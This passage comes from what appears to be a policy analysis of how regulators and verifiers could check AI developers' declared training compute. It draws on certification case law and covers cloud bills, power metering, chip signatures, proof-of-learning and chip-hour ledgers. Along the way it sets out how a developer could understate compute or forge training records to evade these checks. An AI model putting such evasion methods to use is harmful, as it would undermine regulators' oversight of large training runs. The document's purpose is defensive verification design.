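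In a second judgment on the same day, *Pourvoi n° 22-11.541* (2023), the Cour de cassation listed further warning signs, including large and repeated departures from the approved procedures for sterilisation and for handling complaints. The auditors recorded these departures but played down their importance and recommended keeping the certificate, while growing steadily closer to the manufacturer. Recognising a warning sign is therefore not enough if the person who sees it can dismiss it.

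The Cour de cassation confirmed that TÜV was at fault because its auditors had already checked the records containing the anomaly. It did not hold that every notified body must audit purchases. The Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence came closer to saying so. Its press release, *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon* (2021), describes a duty to verify where raw materials came from by examining the manufacturer's stock accounts, because people already suspected that implants could be risky. That is difficult to reconcile with Schmitt. The Cour de cassation set aside the order to compensate because the Aix court had blamed TÜV for implants sold from April 2001, more than a year before the fraud began. A court in Lyon then had to reconsider the compensation order. In January 2026 the Toulon court ordered TÜV to pay 371 women final compensation of between €6,000 and €47,000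 each, EFE reported.

### What the case does to the argument about responsibility

The Court of Justice confirmed that PIP was mainly responsible for its implants, and French judges convicted its managers of fraud. But this did little for the women, because PIP was bankrupt and its insurance was capped at €3 million, or about €460 per victim, according to *Responsabilité de l'Etat et dispositifs médicaux*. A large AI developer is much less likely to go bankrupt, but a thinly funded subsidiary might sign an attestation, and any fine could then be collected only from the subsidiary's assets.

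Germany's Bundesgerichtshof returned to the certifier's liability in *Haftung der vom Hersteller fehlerhafter Silikonbrustimplantate beauftragten Benannten Stelle gegenüber Patientinnen* (2020), after a health insurer sued TÜV to recover about €50,000 it had spent on replacement operations. The court ruled that patients had no claim under TÜV's contract with PIP but could have one in tort, the law of wrongs outside contracts. One of its reasons was that a certifier will lean towards laxity if the manufacturer that hired it can sue for breach of contract when it is too strict, but nobody can sue when it is too lax. The judges sent the case back to a lower court to establish whether TÜV had neglected its duties.

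A compute verifier hired by developers would face the same imbalance, and the German remedy might not work for it. A woman who needs an operation can show an injury and a bill, but nobody suffers an obvious personal loss when a developer reports 8.2 × 10^24 FLOP instead of 2.5 × 10^25, even if the public is less safe as a result. The pressure to be strict would probably have to come from a regulator that can penalise the verifier or remove its licence.

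Courts and insurers have also disagreed about how people read a certificate. The Bundesgerichtshof considered the CE mark a legal condition for selling implants, not a special seal of quality, and saw no evidence that the patients had relied on TÜV's work. The Cour de cassation found that the mark inspires users' trust, including outside the EU. Gen Re, a reinsurer, observes that people associate the mark with a thoroughly tested product, although many products that carry it have not been specifically tested. The French view seems closer to how people behave. According to EFE, TÜV's certification helped PIP sell in more than 60 countries. An official abroad who saw "verified" next to a compute figure would very likely assume that someone had checked the figure itself. If the verifier had checked only the form, the certificate would need to state that and the limited level of assurance it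 offers.

### A form check that can become a substance check

Schmitt suggests an intermediate design in which the verifier checks the form of every attestation. If it comes across evidence that a figure may be false, it must seek evidence from outside the attestation before certifying. Most honest developers would get the cheap, predictable procedure, and the verifier would save its scarce experts for doubtful cases. It would need investigative powers from the beginning, though, because without them it could only raise concerns. TÜV could have a duty to investigate because the directive already allowed it to make unannounced visits and demand documents.

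The legislature should define the warning signs instead of leaving them to the verifier's sense of what looks odd. Some would come from the form check, such as a utilisation above 100 per cent or a corrected input that brings the total below a threshold. The verifier would then ask the developer that mistyped its tokens for proof of the new number instead of accepting it. Other signs would come from outside, such as a tip from an employee. The law should be explicit because, by the logic of the German judgment, the ease with which any developer could leave out some chips would not count as evidence against a particular one. A total just below the threshold might not count either, so legislators should put it on the list if they want it to trigger an investigation.

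This design is weak because a verifier that sees only the developer's papers may never come across a warning sign. TÜV visited PIP's factory, which a form-only verifier would not do, and according to the German judges it still saw nothing suspicious because PIP had prepared what TÜV would see. If a developer consistently understated its chips and training data, nothing on the list would apply unless somebody came forward with evidence.

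The design also gives verifiers a reason to examine less. In the German case, TÜV benefited from having learned of the American warning so late. In the French case, its auditors' examination of the purchasing department counted decisively against it. A cautious lawyer who read both sets of judgments might advise a verifier to examine as few files as possible.

The simplest remedy is to require the verifier to check something the developer did not write. At PIP, comparing the total gel bought with the total implants made would have been enough to raise suspicion. For compute, the cloud company might send a statement of chip-hours directly to the verifier, which would have to compare it with every attestation. This would go beyond a pure check of form, but would add only one document. The verifier could also examine a few attestations in depth each year without needing grounds for suspicion.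 The EU has moved in that direction with notified bodies, and has issued benchmarks for unannounced audits. A developer that can't predict whether the verifier will ask for its bills has to keep its attestations consistent with other companies' records.

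## Testing the figure against documents and outside records

A verifier that wants to check more than an attestation's form can use six kinds of evidence, none of which requires new technology. Some of it comes from the developer and some from people who had no part in writing the attestation. The source often matters more than the precision, because a rough figure from someone with no reason to lie can expose a fraud that an exact figure from the developer would hide.

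| Evidence | Data needed | Who holds the data | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement between the two estimates | Chip-hours, peak speed, utilisation, parameters, tokens | The developer | Usually within a factor of 2 |
| Cloud records | Chips rented, hours, network and power readings | The cloud company | Exact for chip-hours, but only an upper limit for any one run |
| Electricity use | Metered energy, and the power each chip needs | The electricity supplier and the data centre's operator | Rough, and an upper limit if the site does other work |
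| Chip purchases | Number, type and delivery date of chips | Chip makers, server makers and the buyer | An upper limit, often many times too high |
| Model performance | Test scores, and the compute of comparable models | Anyone who can use the model | Probably no better than a factor of 3 |
| Employee reports | What someone saw or can document | Staff of the developer or the cloud company | Anything from exact to useless |

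### Two estimates for Llama 3.1 405B

Meta has published enough about Llama 3.1 405B, an open language model it released in 2024, for outsiders to estimate its training compute both ways. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 405 billion parameters and a pre-training budget of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. By the short formula, 6 · P · D, that budget is enough for about 15.6 trillion tokens. The paper also includes Meta's prediction, based on small-scale experiments, that 16.55 trillion tokens would be best for a model of nearly this size. That figure is easy to mistake for the amount of data Meta used in training.

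Erben and colleagues give a more detailed count of 4.06 × 10^25 FLOP, about 7 per cent higher. Attention, which the short formula leaves out, can explain the difference. In a model this wide, it adds about 4 per cent to the computation for passages of 8,000 tokens and about two-thirds for passages of 131,000. Meta used very long passages for only about 5 per cent of the tokens, so attention adds roughly 7 per cent overall.

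For the hardware-based estimate, the chip-hours come from Meta's model card, a summary sheet published with the model. The copy in Microsoft Azure's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B* lists 30.84 million hours on H100s for the 405B model. Meta's paper reports utilisation of between 38 and 43 per cent at different stages, and 41 per cent when 16,384 chips were working on passages of 8,000 tokens. With the H100's 16-bit peak speed, this gives

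C = 30.84 × 10^6 hours · 3,600 seconds · 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP/s · 0.41 ≈ 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP

| Estimate | Result (10^25 FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Short formula | 3.8 |
| Detailed count, including attention | 4.06 |
| Hardware-based, 38% utilisation | 4.2 |
| Hardware-based, 41% utilisation | 4.5 |
| Hardware-based, 43% utilisation | 4.7 |
| Hardware-based, 41% utilisation, with a tenth of the hours lost | 4.05 |

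The middle hardware-based estimate is 18 per cent above the short formula's result and 11 per cent above the detailed count. Meta's measure of utilisation presumably includes attention, so the detailed count is the fairer comparison.

Lost time could explain the remaining gap. Meta recorded 466 interruptions over 54 days of pre-training, about one every three hours, mostly because of faulty hardware. It puts "effective training time" at more than 90 per cent of the total. If the model card's total includes hours when chips were waiting for a restart, and those hours made up a tenth of it, the hardware-based estimate falls to 4.05 × 10^25, almost exactly the detailed count. But a tenth is the upper limit implied by Meta's figure, and Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that hardware failures reduced Llama 3's utilisation by only about 1 per cent.

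Some of the gap may therefore have another cause. The card describes its hours as the total needed to train each model, which could include fine-tuning, whereas the budget of 3.8 × 10^25 covers only pre-training. A verifier could settle this by asking Meta what the hours include. It would also have to check that it had the hours for the right model. The card gives a total of 39.3 million hours for three models, and anyone who used that total for the largest would get 5.7 × 10^25.

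### How much the agreement proves

Agreement between the two estimates is weaker evidence than it looks, because Meta calculates utilisation partly from the model's architecture. Its measure, model FLOP utilisation, is the number of tokens the chips process per second, multiplied by the operations each token should need and divided by the chips' combined peak speed. When someone puts this into the hardware formula, the number of chips and their peak speed cancel out, leaving

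C = tokens per second · seconds of training · operations per token

This is the architecture-based estimate with the number of tokens written as speed multiplied by time. The comparison still tests whether the chip-hours are consistent with the reported speed and quantity of data, but it can't detect a mistake in the operations per token, because both sides use the same value for it.

A verifier can avoid the problem by assuming a typical range of utilisation instead of using the developer's. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, an account of how the organisation fills gaps in its database of models, gives 30 to 50 per cent for large training runs, while Erben and colleagues give 20 to 60 per cent for language models. Little public data supports either range. In one analysis, Epoch AI had utilisation estimates for only 22 models.

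For Llama 3.1 405B, the chip-hours alone, if true, show which thresholds the model exceeds, even across the wider range of utilisation. At 20 per cent utilisation, 30.84 million chip-hours come to 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP, and at 60 per cent to 6.6 × 10^25. Utilisation would have to be below about 9 per cent for the model to fall under the EU's higher threshold, and above 91 per cent for it to reach the American one.

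Erben and colleagues report that the two methods can differ by up to a factor of 2, which makes it harder to treat a discrepancy as a sign of fraud. But that figure comes from comparisons in which researchers had to guess some of the inputs. When developers had disclosed everything, the estimates were similar. A verifier with a complete attestation should therefore expect a closer match, and should at least ask for an explanation if the estimates differ by a factor of nearly 2. If one estimate is above a threshold and the other is below it, the verifier has reason to ask for more evidence, no matter how small the gap is.

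The comparison also can't detect a developer that falsifies both sets of inputs consistently, like the one in the first example. Every figure in the Llama comparison comes from Meta. There is no sign that any of them is false, but if Meta had divided both the chip-hours and the training tokens by five, the two estimates would match just as well, and both would be below 10^25. To detect this, the verifier would need at least one input that the developer didn't supply.

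### Cloud companies' records

A cloud company rents out computers by the hour, so it has to record which machines each customer used and for how long. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, proposed using these records to enforce AI rules. Cloud companies could identify large customers, keep records of their use, check what those customers reported to regulators and sometimes cut off those who broke the rules. Erben and colleagues took their proposal for checking declared runs from this work.

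Heim and colleagues drew on interviews with six cloud companies and on published privacy policies to find out what such companies already know. Bills show the type of hardware and the hours of use, which a customer would find difficult or impossible to alter. Cloud companies also monitor power consumption and traffic between machines to keep their equipment working, and some record how busy each chip is. The companies normally can't see a customer's code or data, and the proposal doesn't require them to.

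Most simply, the cloud company can multiply the chips' combined peak speed by the rental time and an assumed utilisation. Heim and colleagues call the result a theoretical compute budget. For an empirical budget, the company replaces the assumed utilisation with measurements, such as utilisation data recorded by the chips. Heim and colleagues estimate that a 10^26 FLOP run would take about 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34 per cent utilisation. The peak speed used above gives about 38,000, but only a handful of customers rent even that many, so few would need either calculation.

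Both budgets give only an upper limit for a training run, because the customer may have used some of the chips for something else. Suppose the developer in the first example rented its 12,000 H100s from a cloud company for 60 days. The bill would show 17.28 million chip-hours, three times what the developer reported. The developer could reply that it trained the model on 4,000 of the chips and used the other 8,000 to answer customers' questions with an older model.

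The verifier would then need to know what the 8,000 chips were doing. Heim and colleagues expect large training runs to look different from other work because thousands of chips exchange data in regular patterns, run at a fairly constant rate and send little to the internet. Chips serving the public would send out answers all day. Researchers have trained software on such measurements to tell AI jobs apart, and one system was 95 per cent accurate across ten types of model. But the researchers mostly ran the jobs themselves, in more controlled conditions than those in a commercial data centre, and nobody was trying to deceive them. Heim and colleagues also warn that even a 5 per cent error rate could be too high if each false alarm goes to a regulator.

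An upper limit is more useful for showing that a developer stayed below a threshold than for showing that it crossed one. If a developer's bills for a whole year cover too few chip-hours to reach 10^25 FLOP at any plausible utilisation, it can't have done a run of that size on those machines. The check is less certain near the threshold. A bill for exactly the 4,000 chips in the false report would not quite rule out such a run, because those chips would reach 10^25 FLOP in 60 days at about 49 per cent utilisation.

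The limit also applies to only one cloud company, and a developer could split the training between companies or accounts. Heim and colleagues compare this to criminals who split a bank deposit to keep each part below the amount that banks must report. They recommend recording the speed of the computers a customer rents as well as the total computation, so that a customer renting enough for a very large run is noticeable before the total reaches a threshold. This helps more if the developer trains with one company after another than if it uses several modest clusters at once, although training across distant data centres is slower and harder to organise.

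Later work has refined the proposal without removing these difficulties. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) still lists the verification of computing workloads as an unsolved problem. Erben and colleagues consider the technology feasible but the law difficult, since about three-quarters of data centres are outside Europe. They suggest a voluntary version in which developers ask their cloud companies for the records and submit them as proof. An honest developer would lose little by agreeing, and the regulator would know to look next at any developer that refused. The records should go directly from the cloud company to the verifier, because a developer that forwards its own bills can leave some out.

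### When the developer owns the data centre

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B in its own production clusters, using servers and a chip-to-chip network it designed, its own storage system, and its own job-scheduling software. All the systems that recorded the run belonged to Meta, so no cloud company could confirm or dispute the 30.84 million hours.

A cloud company's bills are trustworthy mainly because the company and its customer have opposing interests. The company loses money if it records too few hours, and the customer complains if it records too many, so a false bill would require both to agree to the lie. When one company trains the model and owns the machines, verifiers lose this most independent source of evidence, because nobody on either side of the internal transaction has a financial reason to correct an error that keeps the model below a threshold.

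Heim and colleagues anticipated this and wanted their rules to cover companies that supply computing power to themselves, so that a developer couldn't escape the rules by calling its use internal. That would ensure that records exist, but the developer would still be keeping them itself. Close partnerships are an intermediate case, because a cloud company that has invested in its customer still has to bill correctly but may also profit if the customer's model avoids regulation.

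The problem is worst for the largest developers. Heim and colleagues observe that the most advanced AI research takes place at, or in partnership with, the companies that own the biggest data centres. A start-up training its first model near 10^25 FLOP is more likely to rent computing power, so the verifier would have the best evidence about the developers it has least reason to worry about. For developers that don't rent, it has to look for outside companies that supplied the data centre instead of the computation, most obviously those that sold the electricity and the chips.

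### Electricity use

A verifier can use metered electricity to estimate chip-hours, the number of chips running multiplied by the hours they ran. Epoch AI estimates a cluster's power draw by multiplying the number of chips by the rated power of each, then by 1.82 to account for the rest of the servers and, for 2025, by 1.08 for cooling and other building needs. An H100 is rated at 700 watts, or about 1.4 kilowatts with these additions. Dividing the metered energy by that figure gives the chip-hours, which the verifier can then use in the hardware formula.

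In the invented case, 12,000 H100s would draw about 16.5 megawatts and use about 24 gigawatt-hours in 60 days. The 4,000 in the false report would draw about 5.5 megawatts and use about 8 gigawatt-hours. The electricity supplier's meter would easily show the difference if the building ran only this training job. Buildings usually run other work too, so the developer could again attribute the difference to that. For example, Meta's cluster had about 24,000 chips, and Llama 3's pre-training used at most about 16,000 of them.

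Converting electricity use into a number of operations is also imprecise. Chips often draw less than their rated power, and Heim and colleagues point out that power doesn't rise in proportion to the work done, so two programs could use the same energy but perform quite different numbers of operations. A verifier could narrow the range of estimates by measuring similar chips during a known training job. Without that measurement, electricity data are more useful for detecting that two-thirds of a cluster is missing than for determining whether a model used 9 × 10^24 or 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

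The timing of electricity use may be more informative than the total. When thousands of chips train one model, they pause and restart together, and Meta found that this could instantly change a data centre's power consumption by tens of megawatts. Meter readings taken at short intervals might therefore show when a large run began and ended, and roughly how many chips took part, since 4,000 H100s, for example, can't produce a 15-megawatt swing. The supplier would need to have kept those readings, and a developer could disguise the pattern by giving the chips other work during the pauses.

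An energy figure from the developer is much less useful than a meter reading, because the developer may have calculated it from the chip-hours. The Llama 3.1 model card lists 700 watts per chip, the chip's maximum, for all three models. Each model's reported emissions come to about 0.29 kilograms of carbon dioxide per chip-hour. Meta evidently multiplied the hours by a constant, so the emissions can't independently confirm the hours. Its method for Llama 2, quoted in the Hugging Face discussion *What is the methodology used to measure the carbon footprint of training*, also used rated power, and left out cooling and the rest of the server. The AI Act lets developers document either known or estimated energy consumption, so a verifier should find out which kind of figure it has.

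### Chip purchases

Chip makers know how many chips they sold to each direct customer, and server makers and shippers know where many of them went. An estimate from these records uses the hardware formula with the buyer's entire stock of chips instead of the number it reported. Erben and colleagues suggest requiring sellers to disclose large transactions, mainly so that regulators know who owns enough chips for a large run. The same records can test an attestation. If a developer claims to have trained a model on 4,000 chips of an older type, but had replaced them all with H100s before the run, the delivery dates will contradict the claim.

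For a large company, the upper limit is too high to be much use. Erben and colleagues note that Meta publicly announced the acquisition of 350,000 H100s. If Meta had run all of them at 41 per cent utilisation for 78 days, about the time 16,384 chips would take to accumulate 30.84 million chip-hours, it could have performed nearly 10^27 operations. That is more than twenty times Llama 3.1 405B's total, so checking against the limit would not detect an understatement by a factor of three. For a small company that bought 5,000 chips and rents none, the limit is much tighter.

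Purchase records also leave out chips that a developer leased, borrowed from a partner or bought second-hand, and they may include chips that are still in boxes or waiting for a power connection. Delivery records are best used together with electricity bills, because delivery records show how many chips a site could have been running and the bills show roughly how many it was running.

### Working backwards from performance

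A verifier can also estimate training compute from the finished model. Scaling laws are formulas fitted to experiments that describe how a language model's errors fall as developers use more parameters, data and compute. Lower error usually means better scores on benchmarks, which are tests of ability, so a verifier can use the scores to estimate the compute. Erben and colleagues suggest this method for spot checks on models reported as clearly below a threshold and for finding undeclared runs, because it needs no confidential information.

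Epoch AI uses a version of this method when a developer discloses little. It collects the scores of models whose compute is known and, for each benchmark, fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute. It then reads off the compute that matches the new model's score on each curve. To test the curves, it hides some scores and checks that the estimates remain reasonable. Where possible, it also limits the comparison to models that use compute about as efficiently and considers what hardware the developer had.

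Compute and performance can be closely related within one family of models. Meta trained small versions of Llama 3 with at most 10^22 FLOP each, and used them with results from Llama 2 to predict how the largest model would do on a set of science questions. The prediction was only slightly too low, even though the largest model used almost 4,000 times as much compute as the biggest of the small ones. A verifier with a developer's own small-scale results could perhaps estimate compute from performance with similar success, but it would again be relying on the developer's documents.

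Estimating training compute from a model's performance magnifies errors. In the 2020 scaling-law paper by Kaplan and colleagues, a model's prediction error fell by only about 5 per cent when compute tripled, so a 5 per cent mistake in predicting that error becomes a threefold mistake in the compute estimate. Better data, better training methods or distillation from a larger model can easily have an effect of that size. An honest developer with an unusually efficient method would therefore look like a cheat, and the verifier would find it hard to disprove a dishonest developer's claim to have such a method. The scaling curves also depend on compute figures that other developers reported, so false reports would distort the standard for judging later ones.

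Epoch AI grades its confidence in each estimate, whichever method it used. It intends its 90 per cent ranges to extend a factor of 3 either way for the most confident estimates, 10 for the middle grade and 31 for the most speculative. A speculative estimate of 10^25 FLOP therefore has a range of about 3 × 10^23 to 3 × 10^26. The GPT-4 estimate is in this group because Epoch relied on second-hand reports of the model's hardware and training time. The ranges are Epoch's own judgements. In its account of its methods, Epoch does not compare past estimates with figures that developers later disclosed, so it gives no measured error rate. Such a comparison would be useful, but developers rarely disclose their training compute.

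A large mismatch between performance and reported compute is therefore a reason to ask questions, but it is weak evidence. In the invented case, the true figure is three times the reported one, which is roughly at the edge of Epoch's narrowest range.

### Employee reports

The people who ran the training job know things that bills and meters don't show. An engineer may have seen the full list of 12,000 chips, and someone in finance may have approved the payment for them. Employees of a cloud company can also notice that a customer's declared use doesn't match the machines it uses. If any of these people supplies a true count of chip-hours, the verifier can use it directly in the hardware formula.

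Employees can also explain why a figure is wrong. In the earlier example of an abandoned run, the legal total depended on whether the developer had reused the old weights. Cloud bills would look the same either way, but the engineer who started the final run would know. An internal message telling staff to leave 8,000 chips out of the report would be better evidence of fraud than any calculation, because it would show intent.

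Erben and colleagues recommend that employees of both developers and cloud companies have secure channels for reporting violations anonymously, and that those who give their names be guaranteed confidentiality and protection from retaliation. Under the AI Act, the EU's general whistleblower directive already covers breaches of the Act. Erben and colleagues leave open whether this is sufficient for AI developers.

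The main weakness of employee reports is that a verifier can't schedule them. Most staff see only part of a project, and the few who know the total may be the ones who falsified it. An employee may also misunderstand a legitimate exclusion or hold a grudge. The verifier should therefore use an unsupported tip to decide which records to request. For instance, if an employee reports that the final run used three data halls instead of one, the verifier can request electricity readings from all three for the weeks of the run before the supplier deletes them.

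## Measuring compute from the machines and accounting for all of it

When one company both trains the model and owns the data centre, the most direct evidence of a training run comes from the machines. Chips can record how much computation they do, and other equipment can record the data passing between them or the power they draw. A verifier that can rely on those records need not trust the developer's figures for how many chips it used or how long they ran.

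Researchers have studied this kind of verification mainly for treaties between rival governments, in which each side would have to trust measurements from data centres that the other controls. None of the AI laws described above requires it. A domestic verifier's task is easier in some ways, because it can send someone to the data centre and a court can fine a company that lies, but it still faces most of the same technical problems.

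### Two questions and six kinds of evidence

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, drew on existing research and 18 expert interviews to work out how governments could check compliance with rules on large-scale AI. They divide the task into establishing that declarations of compute use are accurate and establishing that there are no undeclared uses. The second part requires the verifier to account for all the work done in known data centres and to rule out hidden data centres or large scattered collections of chips. The two parts correspond to the earlier distinction between understated and undeclared runs.

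Baker and colleagues describe six layers of evidence that could answer these questions. One consists of security features built into the chips. Two more use separate devices: taps on the network between chips, and sensors that measure physical quantities such as power. The other three depend on people, through whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence work. If fully developed, each layer could verify compliance by itself, so the system would still work if one failed.

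Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start soonest because they need no new technology, but they work only if someone who knows the truth tells it or is caught lying. The technical layers could give firmer evidence, but Baker and colleagues expect that cheats could get round them until researchers make substantial progress. Their report is a working paper without formal peer review, though it discusses the gaps more openly than some shorter accounts. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), an advisory brief, lists the amount and allocation of compute among the things that could be verified now or in the near future. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, says verification in data centres is possible within a few years if governments make a serious effort. These estimates are easier to reconcile given that measuring compute is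 fairly simple when the owner of the machines cooperates and much harder when the owner is trying to deceive.

### Measurements signed by the chip

A chip can sign a record of its own work. The manufacturer stores a secret key in the chip at the factory. When the chip starts, a feature called secure boot confirms that its built-in control software is an approved version. That software then records details such as the number of operations and the hours in use. To get the record, the verifier sends the chip a random number, and the chip returns the record and the number, digitally signed with the key. The verifier checks the signature against the manufacturer's list of genuine chips to confirm that a genuine chip produced the record. The random number shows that the reply is new. The verifier then adds up the records from all the developer's chips, so it also needs a reliable list of which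 chips the developer has.

A count of operations reveals almost nothing about the model's design or data, so a verifier can't tell from it what the operations were for. Confidential computing can help. It runs a program in a sealed part of the chip, where even the machine's operator can't read it, and lets an outsider confirm which program is running. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes these features as an existing patchwork. It proposes extending them to a whole data centre and adding tamper-evident cameras and access controls that third parties could check.

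The signatures therefore exist, but a trustworthy count of training compute for a regulator still needs to be built on them. Baker and colleagues think this layer could eventually leave the smallest margin of error. They also warn that it has unsolved technical problems, that a verifier may not trust the supplier, and that owners may have to replace chips with weak security. Trust in the supplier should matter less to a European or American regulator examining Nvidia chips than it would to China. It could matter a lot if the developer designs its own chips, as Google does, because the company that trained the model would also control the keys used to authenticate the count.

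Some measurements don't depend on the chip's control software. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) describes giving a chip predetermined tasks and timing its answers, which take longer if the chip is already busy. Another test distinguishes data in the chip's own memory from data held elsewhere, which takes longer to fetch. The paper reports that these delays reveal meaningful patterns of use. This could help a verifier check whether a chip was idle, though it wouldn't show how much compute went into a particular model.

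### Repeating part of the training

A verifier can also check a run by repeating a small part of it. Hengrui Jia and colleagues proposed a version of this in 2021, called proof-of-learning. The developer saves checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights, at regular intervals during training, along with the training settings and the order of the data. The verifier loads one checkpoint, repeats the recorded steps and compares the result with the next checkpoint.

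Suppose a developer declares 1,000 training steps between two checkpoints but ran 3,000. When the verifier repeats the declared 1,000, it will get different weights from those in the second checkpoint. The verifier also has to check the first and last checkpoints in the record. The first should contain random numbers, or else the developer may have started from a model it had already trained. The last should have the same hash as the model on the market.

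The verifier can choose a few intervals at random instead of repeating the whole run. If a share f of the intervals is false and it repeats k of them, its chance of finding at least one false interval is about

1 − (1 − f)^k

If a run has 1,000 intervals and all of them are false, the verifier needs to repeat only one to find a false one. Repeating one interval costs a thousandth of the original run, or about $7,000 for a run at the EU's higher threshold. If only 50 are false, the verifier needs about 60 repeats for a 95 per cent chance of finding one, which would cost about $400,000.

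This assumes that repeating an interval can distinguish a true one from a false one, which has looked less certain since 2021. Chips don't always add numbers in the same order, which changes the rounding, so an honest repeat often gives a slightly different answer. The verifier therefore has to accept answers that are close enough, and this makes forgery possible. Rui Zhang and colleagues in 2022, and Congyu Fang and colleagues in 2023, showed that someone could forge records that passed the check with less work than real training. Fang and colleagues concluded that nobody could prove such a scheme secure without a better understanding of how training works.

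Those forgers were trying to claim training they had not done, so a forgery was only worthwhile if it took little effort. A developer hiding compute instead wants a record of a short run that ends in the weights a long run produced, and it could put a lot of effort into the forgery if staying under the threshold was valuable enough. A forgery that takes a lot of effort would therefore be a problem here, even if it was useless to the forgers Jia and colleagues designed the original test to catch.

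In 2023 Yonadav Shavit adapted the idea for regulators in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* In his scheme, chips would occasionally store a snapshot of their current weights. Inspectors would examine a sample of chips, and the developer would have to produce a training record that accounted for every snapshot they found. The snapshots would make it harder to invent a record later, but the scheme relied on special control software in the chips. Newer designs still repeat only selected parts of the computation but look for other ways to capture the evidence. According to Baker and colleagues, detecting code and data designed to fool a partial repeat is still an unsolved problem. A verifier would now also have to repeat samples of the computation used to generate synthetic data.

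Repeating the training requires the weights, the code and the data, which are the developer's most valuable secrets. The usual solution is to repeat it on a small, physically secured cluster that both parties trust and that outputs only the result.

### Equipment that watches the chips

Thousands of chips training one model have to exchange data constantly. A network tap, a device on the connecting cables, copies this traffic. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya's working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes how taps could be used to verify a data centre's work without revealing it.

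The tap calculates hashes of the traffic and sends only the hashes to the verifier, while the developer keeps the data. The verifier later picks some of the hashes at random and asks for the data behind them. The developer loads that data into an isolated set of computers in the same building. These computers first check that the data matches the hashes, which it won't if the developer has changed anything since the run. They then repeat the work and release an answer in a form that both parties agreed on beforehand. For a compute attestation, the answer might be that the sampled traffic fits, or doesn't fit, the declared model size and number of steps.

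The confidential data never leaves the building, even in encrypted form. Each party also checks the results with hardware it trusts, so they don't need a chip that both trust. This is an advantage over signed measurements, at least between governments.

Cankaya wants the system to work with existing AI chips, take weeks or months to deploy, and cost less than 10 per cent as much as the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1 per cent. Nobody has yet shown that a system can meet these goals at the scale of a large data centre. The building would also need cameras or guards to stop anyone from running a cable around the taps. Baker and colleagues agree that taps could be added to existing chips, but think the strongest versions would require redesigned hardware next to the chips.

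Sensors that measure power are less intrusive because they don't copy data. Unlike the electricity supplier's meter, they could sit beside individual machines, which would make it easier to separate one job from another. The verifier would calculate how much power the declared job should need and compare that with the reading. But researchers still need a reliable way to predict how efficiently a given job should run and what its power use should look like. Without one, a developer can explain an unexpectedly high reading by saying its software was inefficient.

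### Zero-knowledge proofs

In principle, cryptography could remove the need to show anyone the data, even in a sealed room. A zero-knowledge proof shows mathematically that a calculation was correct without revealing anything about its private inputs. The developer first gives the verifier commitments to the weights and training data, which work like hashes and fix the inputs without disclosing them. It then runs a training step and computes a proof that the step turned the committed weights into the next set. The verifier can check the proof with a short test instead of repeating any of the training, and a false proof would almost certainly fail.

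Zero-knowledge proofs are hard to use because producing one can take the developer about a million times as long as the original calculation, even for a very small model. If that ratio held for a training run of a million steps, proving one step would take as much computation as the entire run. A verifier could ask for proofs of much smaller pieces, such as part of one step, and researchers are making the methods faster. Most proof systems also work with exact whole numbers, while training uses rounded fractions, so researchers have to reproduce the chips' rounding inside the proof. Cankaya's plan B is to adopt zero-knowledge proofs if they mature.

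Even a perfect proof would cover only the calculation it describes. A developer could prove every step of its declared run and carry out a second, undeclared run on other machines. To rule that out, the verifier has to know what all the machines were doing.

### A ledger of chip-hours

Compute accounting compares all the reported uses of a set of chips with the total computation those chips could have performed. The verifier multiplies the number of chips by the hours in the period, subtracts each declared use and the idle time, and asks about the remainder.

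Suppose the developer from the first example owns its 12,000 H100s. It says it trained the model on 4,000 of them for 60 days, and it submits the ledger below.

| Entry | Chip-hours (millions) | Share of capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity: 12,000 chips for 1,440 hours | 17.28 | 100% |
| Declared training run | 5.76 | 33% |
| Answering customers' questions | 8.10 | 47% |
| Other research | 1.20 | 7% |
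| Idle: repairs, restarts and spare chips | 1.20 | 7% |
| Remainder | 1.02 | 6% |

At 40 per cent utilisation, the declared run comes to 8.2 × 10^24 FLOP. If the whole remainder had also gone into it, the total would be 9.7 × 10^24, just below the EU's higher threshold. If the chips reported as idle had been training as well, the total would be 1.14 × 10^25, which is above it. The verifier can therefore tolerate the remainder in this case, but only if it has good evidence that those chips were idle. Timing tests or power readings could provide that evidence.

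In the first example, however, all 12,000 chips were training the model. The developer invented the entries for customers and research, but the ledger still balances. Compute accounting forces the developer to say what every chip was doing. This gives the verifier more claims to test, but they can still be false, so Baker and colleagues combine accounting with checks of the declared uses. The verifier might compare the 8.1 million hours with customers' bills, or pick some logged questions at random and run them again.

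The ledger must also record everything in the same unit. Researchers at MIRI have noted that a run declared at 10^25 FLOP may have used 1.5 × 10^25 on the chips because of recomputation, which the Commission's rule lets developers leave out. A verifier comparing the chips' signed count with the attestation would then find 50% more compute than was declared, even if the developer had been honest. Repeating the entire forward pass once adds only a third, so the developer would have to explain the rest, perhaps as steps repeated after a breakdown.

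A verifier could avoid this by asking for both the compute that counts in law and the number of operations the chips performed. It could then repeat a single training step with the developer's software, count the operations both ways and apply the ratio between the two counts to the whole run. Without this test, a developer could hide training by labeling it "recomputation". A ledger in chip-hours mostly avoids the problem, because an hour spent on recomputation is still an hour of the declared run. But an hour on an H100 isn't equivalent to an hour on another type of chip, so a company with several types has to convert their hours to a common unit.

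Deciding which chips to count can be just as hard. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* points out that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models also run on chips operated by cloud partners such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Whether those chips belong in the developer's total is debatable, because the developer earns some of the revenue but may not be able to reassign the chips to research. For checking a training run, a sensible test is whether the developer could have used the chips for training. Under that test, some chips will count for only part of the year, and the verifier will have to know when the developer gained or lost the ability to train on them.

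### Runs outside the ledger

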